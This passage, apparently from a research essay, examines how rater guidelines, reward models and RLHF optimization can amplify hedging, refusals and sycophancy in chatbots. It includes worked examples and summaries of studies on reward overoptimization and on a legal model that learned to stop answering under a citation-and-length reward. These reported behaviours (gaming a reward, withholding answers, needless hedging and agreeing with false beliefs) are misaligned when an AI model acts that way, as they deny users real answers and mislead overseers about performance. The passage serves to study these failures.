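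The company also says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. *SpecEval* (2025), a study that uses LLM judges to check whether models follow their developers' published rules, reports that in one case GPT-4.1 made unrealistic guarantees to a user, although OpenAI's specification calls for the model to be "rationally optimistic". A published rule is therefore good evidence of what a developer wanted, but weaker evidence of what its raters rewarded or what the chatbot does.

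OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 18, 2026, update to the Model Spec that clarifies how a chatbot should handle false or unsupported premises, the problem InstructGPT had in the socks example. In March 2026, OpenAI said it had responded to user feedback with an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". The company apparently saw both too much hedging and too much firmness as faults.

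Instructions for automated graders vary too. The refusal scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* marks hedging down, whereas *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* has different rules for different types of prompt. Sorting prompts by type can be hard. The test set in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* includes everyday social and cultural questions that may seem apolitical, because answers to them can still be biased in their framing.

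### How a comparison loses its rule

Even if raters apply every rule to the right questions, the reward model doesn't learn which rule they applied. In the training formula that Ouyang and colleagues give, each comparison consists of a prompt, the preferred answer and the other answer. Suppose a rater makes three choices:

- On abortion, a summary of both positions beats a verdict, because the rater must not reward taking sides.
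- On a medical question, an answer with a warning beats one without, because the rater is concerned about harm.
- On a historical question, a tentative answer beats a confident one, because the confident one is false.

The rater preferred the more reserved answer each time, but for a different reason. A reward model can reduce its training loss by scoring reserved answers higher in general. It may then also score a reserved answer higher on the question about the fire exits, where none of the three reasons applies.

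The mix of questions in the data affects how likely this is. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comparisons between a balanced answer and a verdict, 900 are on contested questions and 100 on settled ones. If raters choose the balanced answer 80% of the time on contested questions and 20% of the time on settled ones, they choose it in 740 comparisons, or 74% overall. A reward model that learned one preference for all moral questions would score balanced answers about 1.0 point higher, even on the settled questions where raters usually chose the verdict.

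This outcome is avoidable because the reward model's input includes the prompt. The model could learn to score the balanced answer about 1.4 points higher on contested questions and 1.4 points lower on settled ones if the training data has enough examples of both. The risk is greatest when settled moral questions are rare in that data or worded like contested ones.

Dropping ties can also lose information. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's labelers to give equal ranks to outputs of similar quality, then dropped the ties before training the reward model. If labelers tied a hedged and a direct answer in 80 of 100 pairs, preferred the hedged one in 12 and the direct one in 8, the reward model would be trained on only the last 20 pairs. The hedged answer would be preferred in 60% of those, although the labelers had no preference in most of the original 100.

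Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic gave its model judge a written principle with each pair of responses, so people could read the rule behind each decision, but it still trained the reward model on the judge's choices.

OpenAI explained in 2023 that it could not write instructions for every possible input, so it had reviewers rate outputs for a range of examples and relied on the models to generalize from this feedback. Generalizing lets a chatbot handle a new question about abortion, but it could also make the chatbot too reserved about a factory fire. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* describes OpenAI's staff struggling to explain one pattern of avoidance, but an unexplained pattern is not evidence that a neutrality rule had spread.

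A developer could test whether the neutrality rule affects a reward model beyond the topics it was meant for by having raters record the rule behind each choice. The developer would train one model on all the comparisons and another with those decided by the neutrality rule replaced by an equal number of others. If only the first model preferred balanced answers on settled moral questions, the rule was probably the cause.

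Outsiders can't run this test on the best-known chatbots. In 2023, OpenAI released only part of its reviewer guidelines and promised reviewers clearer instructions on controversial figures and themes. OpenAI also says the public Model Spec may leave out some details. Bai and colleagues note that developers often keep their human feedback labels private, and that people can learn little about the aims of training even from public labels, because nobody can summarize the combined effect of tens of thousands of choices.

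## What people choose between balanced and one-sided answers

Labeling guidelines show what developers wanted raters to reward, which may differ from what people prefer without instructions. In the 2026 user study *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, 7,434 Americans rated answers to questions about contested policies. On average, they gave balanced answers slightly lower approval ratings than arguments for their own side, and much higher ratings than arguments for the other side.

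### Approval from both sides

The researchers picked 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and the death penalty. They collected ten questions on each issue, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral ("Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?") to loaded ("Why isn't affirmative action racist?"). Each question had eight answers. Five chatbots each wrote a default answer, and GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer gave each side one short paragraph, then ended with the trade-offs, without giving a verdict.

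Each participant stated a position on four of the issues. For each issue, they read one question with one answer and rated their agreement with "I approve of this AI response" and six other statements. The researchers converted the five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them separately for each side of the issue. Participants never compared two answers directly, so the ratings measure approval of each kind of answer and are only indirect evidence of which kind people would choose.

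An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other tested answer had more approval from one side without having less from the other. Grok's default answers were nearly always off the frontier. The two sides approved of them almost equally, at 0.60 and 0.61, but both sides approved of the balanced answers more. The study's main measure, maximum equal approval, selects the frontier answer with the smallest approval gap between the two sides on each issue.

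| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama Maverick default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
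| Grok 4.1 default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

The balanced answers were on the frontier for 85% of issues and had maximum equal approval for 60%. These percentages overstate how popular balance was. A one-sided answer has almost no chance of scoring highest on a measure of equal approval. Reaching the frontier is also fairly easy. For example, the conservative arguments had the highest approval from the conservative side on 85% of issues, which was enough to put them on the frontier for those issues. The average approval scores are better evidence of what people want.

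Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured perceived slant rather than approval in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025). According to *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, their participants labeled whether an answer favored Democrats or Republicans, and saw a liberal slant in chatbots' answers. Low perceived slant doesn't guarantee approval, since a refusal may favor neither party and still please nobody.

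### What partisans lose with a balanced answer

When a balanced answer replaced an argument for someone's own side, approval fell by 0.06, or about 8%, among people on both sides. When it replaced an argument for the other side, approval rose by 0.21.

The loss was larger on some issues, reaching 26% for the conservative side on abortion and 14% for the liberal side on moving police funding to social services. The researchers attribute these drops to people objecting to any mention of the other side. The balanced answers also had less room for each side's own case, which may have contributed. Agreement that the answer was fair fell by 2% or less on average, so people considered an argument for their own side about as fair as a balanced answer.

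These ratings don't translate directly into the pairwise choices that reward models learn from. Suppose half the raters are liberal and half are conservative, and they compare a liberal argument with a balanced answer. If everyone picked the answer they approved of more, the liberals would choose the argument and the conservatives would choose the balanced answer, producing a tie even though the conservatives felt more strongly. But people choose less consistently when they have only a slight preference. If the liberals chose the argument 55% of the time and the conservatives chose the balanced answer 70% of the time, the balanced answer would win 57.5% of comparisons. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to favor balance on contested issues, although people on each side slightly prefer a one-sided answer that agrees with them.

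Participants also explained their ratings in writing, and a language model sorted the comments by reason. Among people who liked a balanced answer, 66% praised it for presenting both sides. Among favorable comments, 26% of those on one-sided arguments and 20% of those on default answers praised the answer for taking a reasoned stance.

Only 4% of people strongly disliked the balanced answers, compared with 14% for the one-sided arguments. One in ten of those who did complained of false balance, about 15 of the roughly 3,700 people who rated a balanced answer. One wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Surprisingly, 45% of the people who disliked a balanced answer called it one-sided.

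The one-sided arguments were more slanted than a typical direct verdict would be, because the prompt told GPT-5.4 to state the arguments as facts and not attribute them to supporters. The study had no answers in which the chatbot described both sides fairly and then said which it found stronger, so it can't show whether people disliked the opposing verdict itself or the absence of their own side's case. Participants were also rating answers to someone else's question, and people who want help making up their minds might value a verdict more.

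### Acknowledged doubt in preference data

An answer can be balanced without expressing doubt, so people could like balance and still dislike uncertainty. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) looked for the traits that raters reward in three sets of comparisons, drawn from MultiPref, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. MultiPref has several human labels for each pair of answers. PRISM is the most relevant to moral questions because it focuses on controversial and value-laden conversations.

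For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the answer that showed more of a trait, such as acknowledging its own limitations or uncertainty. It could also decide that the trait didn't distinguish the two answers. The researchers then compared these choices with the human labels. If q is the share of pairs in which the trait separates the answers, and a is the share of those pairs in which people preferred the answer with more of it, then

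strength = q × (2a − 1)

Strength runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the trait doesn't help predict people's choices. In the arena data, one answer acknowledged more uncertainty in 27% of pairs, and people preferred that answer in 41% of those pairs. The strength is therefore 0.27 × (2 × 0.41 − 1), or about −0.05. It was 0.01 in MultiPref and −0.01 in PRISM.

Strength is low for any trait that rarely differs between two answers, so the win rate a is easier to interpret. The table gives win rates calculated from the paper's agreement statistics, rounded to the nearest point.

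| Answer that does this more | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty | 53% | 41% | 48% |
| Makes confident statements | 65% | 62% | 61% |
| Includes ethical considerations | 66% | 49% | 64% |
| Has an avoidant tone | 49% | 17% | 41% |
| Refuses to answer | 59% | 13% | 34% |

Raters didn't clearly favor answers that acknowledged uncertainty in any of the three sets, and arena users tended to reject them. This broadly agrees with the slight aversion to weakeners that Zhou and colleagues found in older training data. Confident answers won about three times in five in all three sets. Arena users strongly disliked refusals, while MultiPref's raters leaned toward them, perhaps because some of its prompts came from a collection designed to provoke harmful replies.

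In PRISM, raters had almost no preference about whether an answer acknowledged uncertainty, but they preferred the answer with more ethical considerations in 64% of pairs. Some of those considerations were probably caveats, such as a reminder of who might be harmed. On value-laden topics, raters may therefore like an answer that raises moral complications confidently. A reward model that learned this preference could score answers higher for caveats but not for saying "I'm not sure".

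However, longer answers have room for more ethical considerations, and PRISM's raters also preferred the more verbose answer in about 64% of pairs. The answers in each pair also differ in content, so the correlations don't show what the raters were responding to, as Findeis and colleagues caution.

The trait labels are another source of error. Two of the researchers labeled 101 pairs by hand for ten traits, which didn't include acknowledged uncertainty. When both thought confidence distinguished the answers, they picked the same answer as more confident only 67% of the time. In a separate comparison of chatbots, the researchers replaced Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the labeler, and the measured strength of acknowledged uncertainty changed by up to 0.18 for a single chatbot. That change is larger than any of the effects for this trait in the human data, so the difference between −0.05 and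 0.01 is weak evidence.

### Whether a label expresses a preference

All of this assumes that raters prefer the answers they pick. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often untrue of value-laden judgments. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when people were asked the same political question months apart, their answers were only weakly related on several issues. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

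The paper sorts annotation responses into four kinds:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot, from whatever considerations happen to be salient.
- A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for example when raters understand "helpful" differently.
- A genuine preference stays stable over time and across equivalent wordings of the question.

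Raters who choose at random would affect labels on hedging differently from raters who favor the answer that seems safe. In a hypothetical example, 100 raters compare a verdict with a both-sides answer. Sixty have a real preference, and 42 of them (70%) prefer the verdict. If the other 40 choose at random, the verdict gets 62 votes on average, so it still wins, but by less than it would among raters with a real preference. If those 40 see the both-sides answer as the safe choice and 80% of them pick it, the verdict gets only 50 votes, which is a tie. If slightly more of them picked it, the both-sides answer would win even though most raters with a real preference favor the verdict.

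Asking raters the same questions again would help identify those who choose at random, but it would not show whether raters interpret the instructions differently. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative may consistently choose the answer with two perspectives, while one who takes it to mean actionable may consistently choose the verdict.

Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing human-feedback data to estimate how much inconsistency affects the results. The majority's judgment of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The results therefore depend heavily on whose ratings are included, but the removed ratings weren't necessarily meaningless. Removing any raters can change a close majority, and people who answer inconsistently may also hold different views.

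The objection applies less to judgments with an obvious answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. A rater may well have a stable preference between an answer that condemns the factory owner who locked the fire exits and one that says only that opinions differ. The choice between two thoughtful answers about euthanasia is more likely to depend on what the rater happens to notice.

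### Where a reward model departs from its labels

A reward model's scores can also differ from labels that do express preferences. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) scored 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness with two versions of an OpenAssistant reward model. One version was trained on those comparisons and other data, and an earlier one only on the other data.

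In 57% of pairs, the earlier version gave the higher score to the answer people chose, and the later version did so in 74%. The later version scored the rejected answer higher in the other 26%. These include about 13,000 pairs, 8% of the total, that the earlier version had ranked correctly.

Mistakes in the labels may explain some of the disagreement. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo grade every answer for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its grades favored the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both ranked incorrectly. The remaining 66% may include ties. Two language models can share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that the people were wrong.

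With other labeled features held constant, harmlessness lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points before the reward model was trained and raised it by 2.09 points afterward. The trained model also rewarded refusals more, which fits Anthropic's account of crowdworkers favoring evasive replies to harmful requests. Harmlessness probably doesn't explain the whole reward for refusing, because the analysis treated it as a separate feature.

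This appears to be the same reward model that Zhou and colleagues had tested on capital cities, where it heavily penalized "I'm not sure". A single reward model may therefore both penalize expressions of doubt and reward refusals. But the two results come from very different prompts, and the refusal result relies on GPT-4-Turbo's labels instead of matched pairs.

Some of the reward model's disagreements with its human labels were systematic. When Revel and colleagues rewrote answers in a more positive tone, the model became more likely to contradict the human choice. A preference for positive tone could also lead it to score a both-sides answer above a direct moral verdict, even if the raters hadn't, because a both-sides answer can avoid negative statements such as "he did wrong."

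### Contested and settled questions

OpenAI's written instructions asked for neutrality on contested topics and directness on settled facts. The approval ratings give some support to the first instruction, since both sides liked the balanced answers fairly well. They give no direct evidence about settled moral questions, because the researchers chose issues that divide people. Findeis and colleagues don't separate contested questions from settled ones, and report a single figure per trait for all of PRISM.

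The ratings do allow a rough prediction. Averaging the two sides, people gave 0.745 to an argument they agreed with, 0.475 to one they disagreed with and 0.685 to a balanced answer. If p is the share of people who agree with a verdict, its average approval is

0.745p + 0.475(1 − p)

When opinion is evenly split, the verdict averages 0.61, well below the balanced answer. The two are equal when about 78% of people agree with the verdict. If 95% agreed, the verdict would average 0.73 and beat the balanced answer by about 0.05. The same tastes could therefore lead people to prefer a balanced answer on euthanasia and a verdict on the locked fire exits.

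The prediction assumes that people would rate a balanced answer about a settled wrong as highly as one about gun control, but they might well rate it lower. A balanced answer about the fire exits would have to give half its space to defending the owner, and the reaction to balanced answers on abortion suggests that some people object strongly to hearing a case they find abhorrent. If people did rate it lower, the verdict would lead by more than 0.05.

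Someone also has to decide when a view has enough support to count as a side. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests that if an answer has room for k positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population should have its view represented. A view held by 3% of people would be guaranteed a place only in an answer covering at least 34 positions, so a short answer about the fire exits could leave out the owner's defenders. The rule ignores whether a view is right, so a harmful belief with enough followers would qualify. The researchers mostly accept this because they think excluding a large group would do more damage, but they make an exception for cases such as incitement to violence.

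Their published data could provide a first test of the prediction. The 20 issues probably weren't all equally divisive, and the data include each participant's own position. If a balanced answer loses more approval among people on the larger side as their majority grows, the break-even point of 78% is probably too high. A proper test would still need questions like the one about the fire exits, where almost everyone agrees.

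## How optimization enlarges a small preference for hedging

If raters choose a hedged answer over a direct one 60% of the time, a chatbot trained on their choices could end up hedging in nearly all of its answers, because training favors the highest-scoring answers rather than reproducing the raters' 60/40 split.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the condition under which training makes a behavior more common. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but their main theorem holds for any measurable feature of an answer, including hedging.

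### The reward and the penalty

With the usual penalty for drifting from the base model, here the version that developers start with, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

average score − β × KL(π, base)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y)/π_base(y) over the answers y that the new policy generates, and it is zero if the two policies are identical. A larger β means a heavier penalty. Shapira and colleagues use β for the reciprocal, so in their formulas a larger β means more optimization.

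At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_base(y)) to be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

π(y) = π_base(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy therefore keeps the base model's answers but gives more weight to those with high scores. An answer that the base model never writes keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

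### From 30% to 96%

As a hypothetical example, suppose raters prefer the hedged answer 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4. Suppose also that the base model hedges in 30% of its answers, and that all answers of the same kind, hedged or direct, have the same score.

The odds of a hedged answer from the base model are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The formula multiplies these odds by e^(0.4/β). The new share of hedged answers is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

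| β | Multiplier | New odds | Share of hedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 0.64 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 7.39 | 3.17 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 54.6 | 23.4 | 96% |

When β is 1, the multiplier equals the raters' own odds, 60 to 40. Training in effect multiplies by those odds five times at β = 0.2 and ten times at β = 0.1, which turns a modest majority into near-uniform behavior.

Even at β = 1 the chatbot doesn't reproduce the raters' 60%, because the result also depends on the base model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for two answers, in which training multiplies the base model's share by the share that the reward model implies. The result would be 60% only if the base model hedged half the time. A base model that always gives one of the answers will continue to do so whatever the raters prefer, an extreme case that the paper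 calls "preference collapse".

The penalty does little to stop the increase. Moving from 30% hedging to 100% adds at most ln(1/0.3) to the divergence, or about 1.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At β = 0.1, that increases the penalty by at most 0.12 points, while the average score rises by 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 points. The 40% of raters who preferred the direct answer narrow the gap between the two answers' scores, but the hedged answer still scores 0.4 points higher every time.

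Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the same β could leave hedging almost unchanged with one reward model and make it nearly universal with another.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without training the chatbot further. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If every hedged answer outscores every direct one, the choice is direct only when all N answers are direct. The share of hedged answers is therefore

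1 − 0.7^N

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are hedged and the reward model always scores hedged answers above direct ones. Picking the highest-scoring sample then gives a hedged answer whenever at least one sample is hedged. The probability of this is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, with four samples and 99.7% with sixteen. The size of the raters' preference doesn't change these figures, because the reward model would still rank hedged answers higher if raters preferred them only 51% of the time.

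Real answers also differ in accuracy, length and other ways, which weakens this effect considerably. Suppose the scores of each kind of answer follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the averages are still 0.4 points apart. The highest-scoring of four answers is then hedged about 39% of the time, and the highest-scoring of sixteen about 46%.

The same variation leaves the optimum under the KL penalty at 76% for β = 0.2, because it raises the average of e^(r/β) by the same factor for both kinds of answer. But the average score at that optimum would be about 5 points, or five standard deviations, above the base model's, and a real training run might stop well short of that.

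### The covariance condition

Let g be 1 if an answer hedges and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that the best policy changes the share of hedged answers by

Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is calculated over the base model's answers. Hedging becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that hedged answers have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than direct ones. For a behavior that is either present or absent, the change can also be written as

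p(1 − p)(m_H − m_D) / Z

Here p is the base model's share of hedged answers, and m_H and m_D are the averages of e^(r/β) among its hedged and direct answers. Only the gap between the scores matters, so we can set the direct score in the illustration to 0. At β = 0.2, m_D is then 1, m_H is 7.39 and Z is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.92. The share of hedged answers rises by 0.21 × 6.39 / 2.92 = 0.46, from 30% to 76%, as before.

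The factor p(1 − p) is small when the base model almost never hedges. Shapira and colleagues write that this effectively eliminates amplification, but that is true only when optimization is fairly weak. If the base model hedged in 1% of its answers, the same gap would raise that share to 7% at β = 0.2 and 36% at β = 0.1.

When the penalty is very heavy, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the condition reduces to a comparison of average scores. Shapira and colleagues tested whether this comparison predicts changes in sycophancy. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with open reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection, applied to answers from a different chatbot, increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced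 it on the others.

This supports the predicted direction of change, but for agreement rather than hedging. The agreeing and correcting answers also came from different instructions. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may therefore have differed in style, including how much they hedged, and that these differences may have affected the reward models' scores.

### When optimization reduces hedging

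If the score gap is negative, the same multiplication reduces hedging. With a gap of −0.4, hedging would fall from 30% to 5% at β = 0.2 and to 1% at β = 0.1. The best of four samples would be hedged only if all four were hedged, which happens less than 1% of the time. Most of the reward models tested on tentative factual answers had a negative gap, so optimizing against them should remove expressions of doubt, including justified ones.

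Optimization can also reduce hedging even when hedged answers score higher on average. Shapira and colleagues show that a few very high scores in the group with the lower average can reverse the effect. Suppose the base model again hedges 30% of the time and every hedged answer scores 0.4. Of the direct answers, 95% score 0, and the other 5%, which give an unusually clear and well-argued verdict, score 2. The direct answers then average only 0.1.

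| Optimization | Share of hedged answers |
|---|---|
| β = 1 | 33% |
| β = 0.5 | 21% |
| β = 0.2 | 0.3% |
| Best of 4 | 67% |
| Best of 16 | 56% |
| Best of 100 | 3% |

Light optimization makes hedging more common because most direct answers score lower than hedged ones. Stronger optimization makes the chatbot write more like the few direct answers that score very high, so hedging becomes less common. A researcher who reported only average scores would wrongly predict that strong optimization increases hedging, so the highest-scoring answers of each kind are worth reporting too.

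The share of comparisons that hedged answers win can also be misleading, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins in the average score. If the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly, the average score gap between hedged and direct answers equals the average log-odds that raters choose the hedged one. Suppose nine in ten hedged answers beat a direct answer 60% of the time, but the tenth is so evasive that it loses 99% of the time. Hedged answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average score is about 0.1 lower than that of direct answers.

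Very light optimization would then reduce hedging slightly, but at β = 0.2 hedging would rise to about 75%, because the chatbot can drop the evasive answers and keep the hedged ones that raters liked.

### Amplifying a feature that the reward model dislikes

The covariance depends on the answers the chatbot writes. Its hedged answers may be better or worse than its direct ones in other ways, so a reward model that penalizes hedges when two answers have the same content could still make hedging more common.

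In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) produced this effect with a harmless feature, the word "AI". They trained a chatbot to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that used "AI" or bad answers that didn't. Then they applied best-of-N selection with four reward models from other developers.

They first checked these reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers with similar content, one with the word and one without. All four usually preferred the version without it. But when the models scored the chatbot's own answers, the average score was higher for those with the word.

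| Reward model | Matched pairs won by the answer with "AI" | Average score of the chatbot's answers with "AI" | Average score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 | 24% | −6.3 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 14% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 13% | 6.4 | −0.1 |
| QRM | 30% | 2.4 | 1.4 |

With all four, the word became more common as N grew. The reward models were choosing better answers, and the word came with them.

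Hahm and colleagues also varied how closely the word correlated with quality, using reward models trained on comparisons of the chatbot's own answers. When answers with the word were only slightly better, its frequency rose from 11% with one sample to 33% with the best of sixteen. When answers with and without the word were about equally good, its frequency didn't rise. In another version, the chatbot used the word in 45% of its answers whatever the prompt. The word then appeared in 82% of answers selected as the best of four and 97% of those selected as the best of sixteen. If answers with the word had always scored higher, these figures would have been 91% and nearly 100%.

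The same thing could happen with hedging. Suppose a reward model takes off 0.2 points for a hedge, but the chatbot's hedged answers tend to be more thorough and gain 0.6 points for that. Hedged answers would then score 0.4 points higher overall, and hedging would rise as in the first illustration. To predict what training will do, researchers need to score a sample of the chatbot's own answers as well as matched pairs.

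The experiment exaggerates the likely size of the effect, because the answers without the word were deliberately terrible. The prompt for these answers called for orders to do harmful things, with no warning of the consequences. Hahm and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such a link between quality and an unwanted feature arises in ordinary training. Hedged and direct answers from a real chatbot probably differ much less in quality than the answers in the experiment.

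### Subtracting a penalty for the behavior

Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for the unwanted behavior by just enough to stop it from increasing. For hedging, the corrected reward would be r − λ for a hedged answer and r for a direct one, with

λ = β ln(m_H / m_D)

or zero if this is negative. In the first illustration at β = 0.2, λ is 0.2 × ln 7.39 = 0.4, which cancels the gap and leaves hedging at 30%. They prove that, among policies that don't increase the behavior, this correction gives the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result. It doesn't change how the reward model ranks hedged answers against each other.

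Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work for new prompts, so they also describe a single penalty for a class of prompts. They did not test either version in training, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

The method is harder to apply to hedging. Shapira and colleagues penalize agreement only when the user's belief is false, whereas hedging is often appropriate. Penalizing hedging on every moral question would discourage balanced answers about euthanasia as well as evasive ones about locked fire exits, so the developer would first have to separate settled questions from contested ones. The correction also keeps hedging at the base model's rate, which may be too high or too low.

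The penalty also needs a reliable detector of hedging. If the detector counts phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps", the chatbot could avoid the penalty by giving vague answers without those phrases. Shapira and colleagues raise the same concern about detecting agreement, which a chatbot can express through selective framing.

Changing the reward model without specifying the behavior to prevent may not work either. Hahm and colleagues tried three methods designed to make reward models harder to exploit. Chatbots trained with two of them, InfoRM and RRM, used the word "AI" in at most 59% and 67% of answers during training, but beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. The chatbot trained with the third, WARM, won more than 90% of comparisons but used the word in every answer.

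### How far to optimize

Researchers knew before these studies that optimizing against a reward model can go too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy models. As they optimized a chatbot against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score followed

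d(a − b d) for best-of-N selection

d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy, among other things. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. Going twice as far as the peak, measured by d, therefore cancels the whole improvement. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to results for up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

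*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's choices in place of the gold score. These methods therefore still over-optimize, even without a separate reward model.

Over-optimization occurs if the reward model overestimates how much people like hedging. The chatbot might then improve for a while as it learned to write better answers, and get worse as more of its gains in reward came from hedging. The rise in the first illustration is different because the reward model correctly predicted that 60% of raters preferred the hedged answer. A chatbot that hedged 96% of the time would therefore please raters more often, and the gold score would not fall, although the 40% who preferred direct answers would rarely get one.

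Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given divergence from the starting model, the penalty raised the chatbot's proxy score but not its gold score, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. A heavier penalty might therefore limit how much a chatbot learns to hedge, but it would also limit what else it learns.

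More comparisons allow more optimization, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that the best achievable gain grows with

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the peak gold score closely followed the square root of ln M. With the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted almost equally well. On their account, a developer should raise K in step with ln M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats.

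A limit chosen this way would probably not prevent a chatbot from hedging all the time. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples, as Gao and colleagues did, produces a KL divergence of about 6 nats, while raising the share of hedged answers from 30% to 100% requires only 1.2.

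## A legal model that stopped answering and a moral model that grew more decisive

Training can make a chatbot commit to an answer more or less often, depending on which answers score highest. Two experiments from 2026 had opposite results. A legal model trained on a reward for citations, jargon and length gave a proper answer to only 11% of yes-or-no questions, down from 90%. A moral model trained on a reward for good arguments became more direct and more consistent, but its judgment didn't improve. Neither experiment used a reward model trained on human comparisons, so both are only indirect evidence about ordinary RLHF.

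### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The instructions required the model to end with exactly "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

The reward came from a formula that Sahoo and Shenk wrote by hand:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

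The program measured each feature in standard deviations from the original model's average, with a cap of 3 in either direction. The formula did not measure whether the response was correct or gave an answer at all. For each question, the model wrote eight responses, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely.

Sahoo and Shenk then tested the model on 320 new questions.

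| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, when the model answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

The drop in accuracy came entirely from missing answers. After training, the model answered only 10.9% of the questions, or about 35, and got 65.7% of those right, so its overall accuracy was 7.2%. That is too few answers to tell whether it became better or worse at law. On a separate set of 84 questions, its accuracy when it answered fell from 54% to 20%, but it answered only five questions after training and got one right.

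One question was about a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a contract in force when one provision is unlawful. The original model replied "Answer: Yes", which was correct. The trained model wrote 203 words explaining the clause but never answered the question. The part that the paper prints has no tentative wording and no opposing view.

### When not answering is optimal

Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal strategy under a reward like this one. They mainly assume that the model can write equally long text, with as many citations and as much jargon, with or without an answer line. A model that never answers then scores as high as one that always answers, if their texts are otherwise alike. It scores higher than a model that sometimes gives very short answers, because such answers have few of the rewarded features. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while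 the average response in the second half of training scored about 1.0.

The proof shows less than the word "optimal" suggests, because if the answer line doesn't affect the reward, a long response that ends with an answer is optimal too. Long responses that don't answer beat short answers because of their length, and a long response would also beat a short one that didn't answer.

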